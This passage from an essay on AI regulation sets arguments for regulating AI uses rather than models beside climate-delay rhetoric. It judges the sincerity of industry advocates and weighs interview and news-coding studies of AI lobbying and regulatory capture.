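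Doomism fits worst, because few opponents of model rules think disaster is certain. Casado and others doubt that anyone has shown it to be likely. That is closer to what Lamb and colleagues call climate-impact scepticism, which they keep separate from the arguments for delay. Toner expects capabilities to spread whatever governments do, but she treats that as a reason to prepare.

Classifying an argument by a single phrase can mislead. Lamb and colleagues illustrate doomism with a line from The New Yorker in 2019, "To prepare for it, we need to admit that we can't prevent it". The line comes from the subheading of an essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who says in the essay itself that there is still a strong practical and ethical case for cutting emissions.

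Lamb and colleagues write that arguments for delay often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith, and they do not claim to know how common each argument is. In their view, an argument becomes a means of delay when it misrepresents the facts, stirs up conflict or treats action as impossible. By that standard, CalChamber's comparison of SB 1047 with making engine designers "automatically liable" was closer to a delay argument than Newsom's point that a small model could be as dangerous as a large one, because only the comparison misdescribed the bill.

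People who want strong action can cause delay too. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, gives the example of campaigners who insist on transforming society and dismiss smaller steps. A supporter of model rules would make the same mistake by opposing money for hospital security because it doesn't regulate frontier developers.

### Judging an argument and judging its advocate

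Investors in AI companies stand to gain if developers have fewer duties, so it is reasonable to ask whether they believe what they say about regulating uses. *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) reviews how researchers answer that kind of question about climate policy. Lamb and Mattila suggest checking whether a speaker has a material interest in delay, acts in line with the rhetoric, and has a record of opposing action. A speaker is also more suspect if he or she makes many weak claims in quick succession, leaves it unclear whether any action is needed, or is a professional communicator who should know how the message will come across. They recommend stating the result as a degree of confidence, because nobody can observe another person's motives.

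The answers to these questions are mixed for a16z. The firm has an obvious financial interest and employs professional advocates. It also backed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to regulate uses. But it has published detailed alternatives, which it would have little reason to do if it only wanted to stall.

The firm could still be right that a ten-person startup would struggle with an impact assessment. That depends on how much an assessment costs and who has to write one. Lamb and Mattila similarly treat the study of intent as an addition to checking facts and logic, and they warn against using the idea of climate delay to shut down discussion of real concerns.

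Supporters of regulating AI models also have interests at stake. Anthropic's business depends partly on its reputation for safety, and it already does much of what the laws it supports would require. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, a former congressional staffer says that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. These interests are a reason to read Anthropic's draft bill closely, but they are not evidence that testing models is useless.

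### What studies of AI lobbying have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in government, universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked how industry influences policy and whether this could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation towards their own interests at the public's expense.

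In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers regard as the problem. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Three experts said that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose systems. One of them, from a European think tank, said that capture could weaken a law by, for example, shifting requirements from developers to deployers. These accounts are direct testimony that companies have used the argument for regulating uses as a lobbying strategy.

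The testimony is also thin because it comes from three anonymous people. The researchers did not choose their experts at random, and they studied only harmful influence, leaving out cases where a company's advice improved a policy. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of these, an economist, said that worries about barriers to entry, which opponents of SB 1047 shared, did not apply to training runs that cost a billion dollars.

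Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome against the public interest. A critic therefore cannot prove that use rules are bad policy by calling them the product of capture, because the critic would have to show that first.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Forty-nine of the articles also contain stock justifications, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

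These figures are weak evidence of how common capture is, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. They took 25 articles from their own collection on the subject. The other 75 came from Reuters, mostly from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, so the results depended heavily on which articles were chosen.

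The judgments were also difficult. Two people read each article independently, and they initially recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled most of these differences by discussion and dropped cases where they could not agree. One mechanism on the list is minimising the risks of AI, so a company that correctly said a risk was small might have been counted as attempting capture.

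The 11 recurring justifications do not include the claim that governments should regulate uses instead of models. The study is a useful catalogue of methods, but it provides no evidence for or against the suspicion that this argument is a cover for something else.

### Whether advocates supported the defences they named

A better test of sincerity is whether people who said "regulate uses" or "build defences" later supported the measures they named. Lamb and Mattila would call this comparing behaviour with rhetoric. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, but neither they nor Birhane and colleagues applied this test to opponents of model rules.

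Opponents of SB 1047 have a mixed record of supporting the alternatives to it. OpenAI opposed the bill and also runs a grant programme for cybersecurity, so it has paid for some of the defences that opponents recommended. TechNet opposed the bill too, but then lobbied to delay Colorado's law on AI in hiring and lending, a use rule. TechNet's defenders can reply that the law was bad, and the legislature did eventually replace it. That reply would be more convincing if TechNet had campaigned as hard for a use rule it considered good.

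A fuller test would compare the money and effort each company or trade group spent on fighting duties for developers with what it spent on seeking funds for fraud investigators, DNA screening or the maintainers of software such as PHP. A group that did only the first would be using adaptation as an excuse, like an oil company that praised sea walls but never supported a tax to build them.

Even a damning result would not refute the argument, because people with nothing comparable to gain also make it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have made the most detailed case for putting defences downstream, are academics, not investors in AI startups. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees observed that companies can promote academics who already agree with them by inviting them onto advisory boards or endowing professorships. Industry money may therefore help explain why an argument gets so much attention,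 even when the money did not influence the person who first made it.

A lobbyist who cites Narayanan and Kapoor to oppose every duty on developers also leaves out some of their recommendations, such as requiring companies that host models to report misuse.
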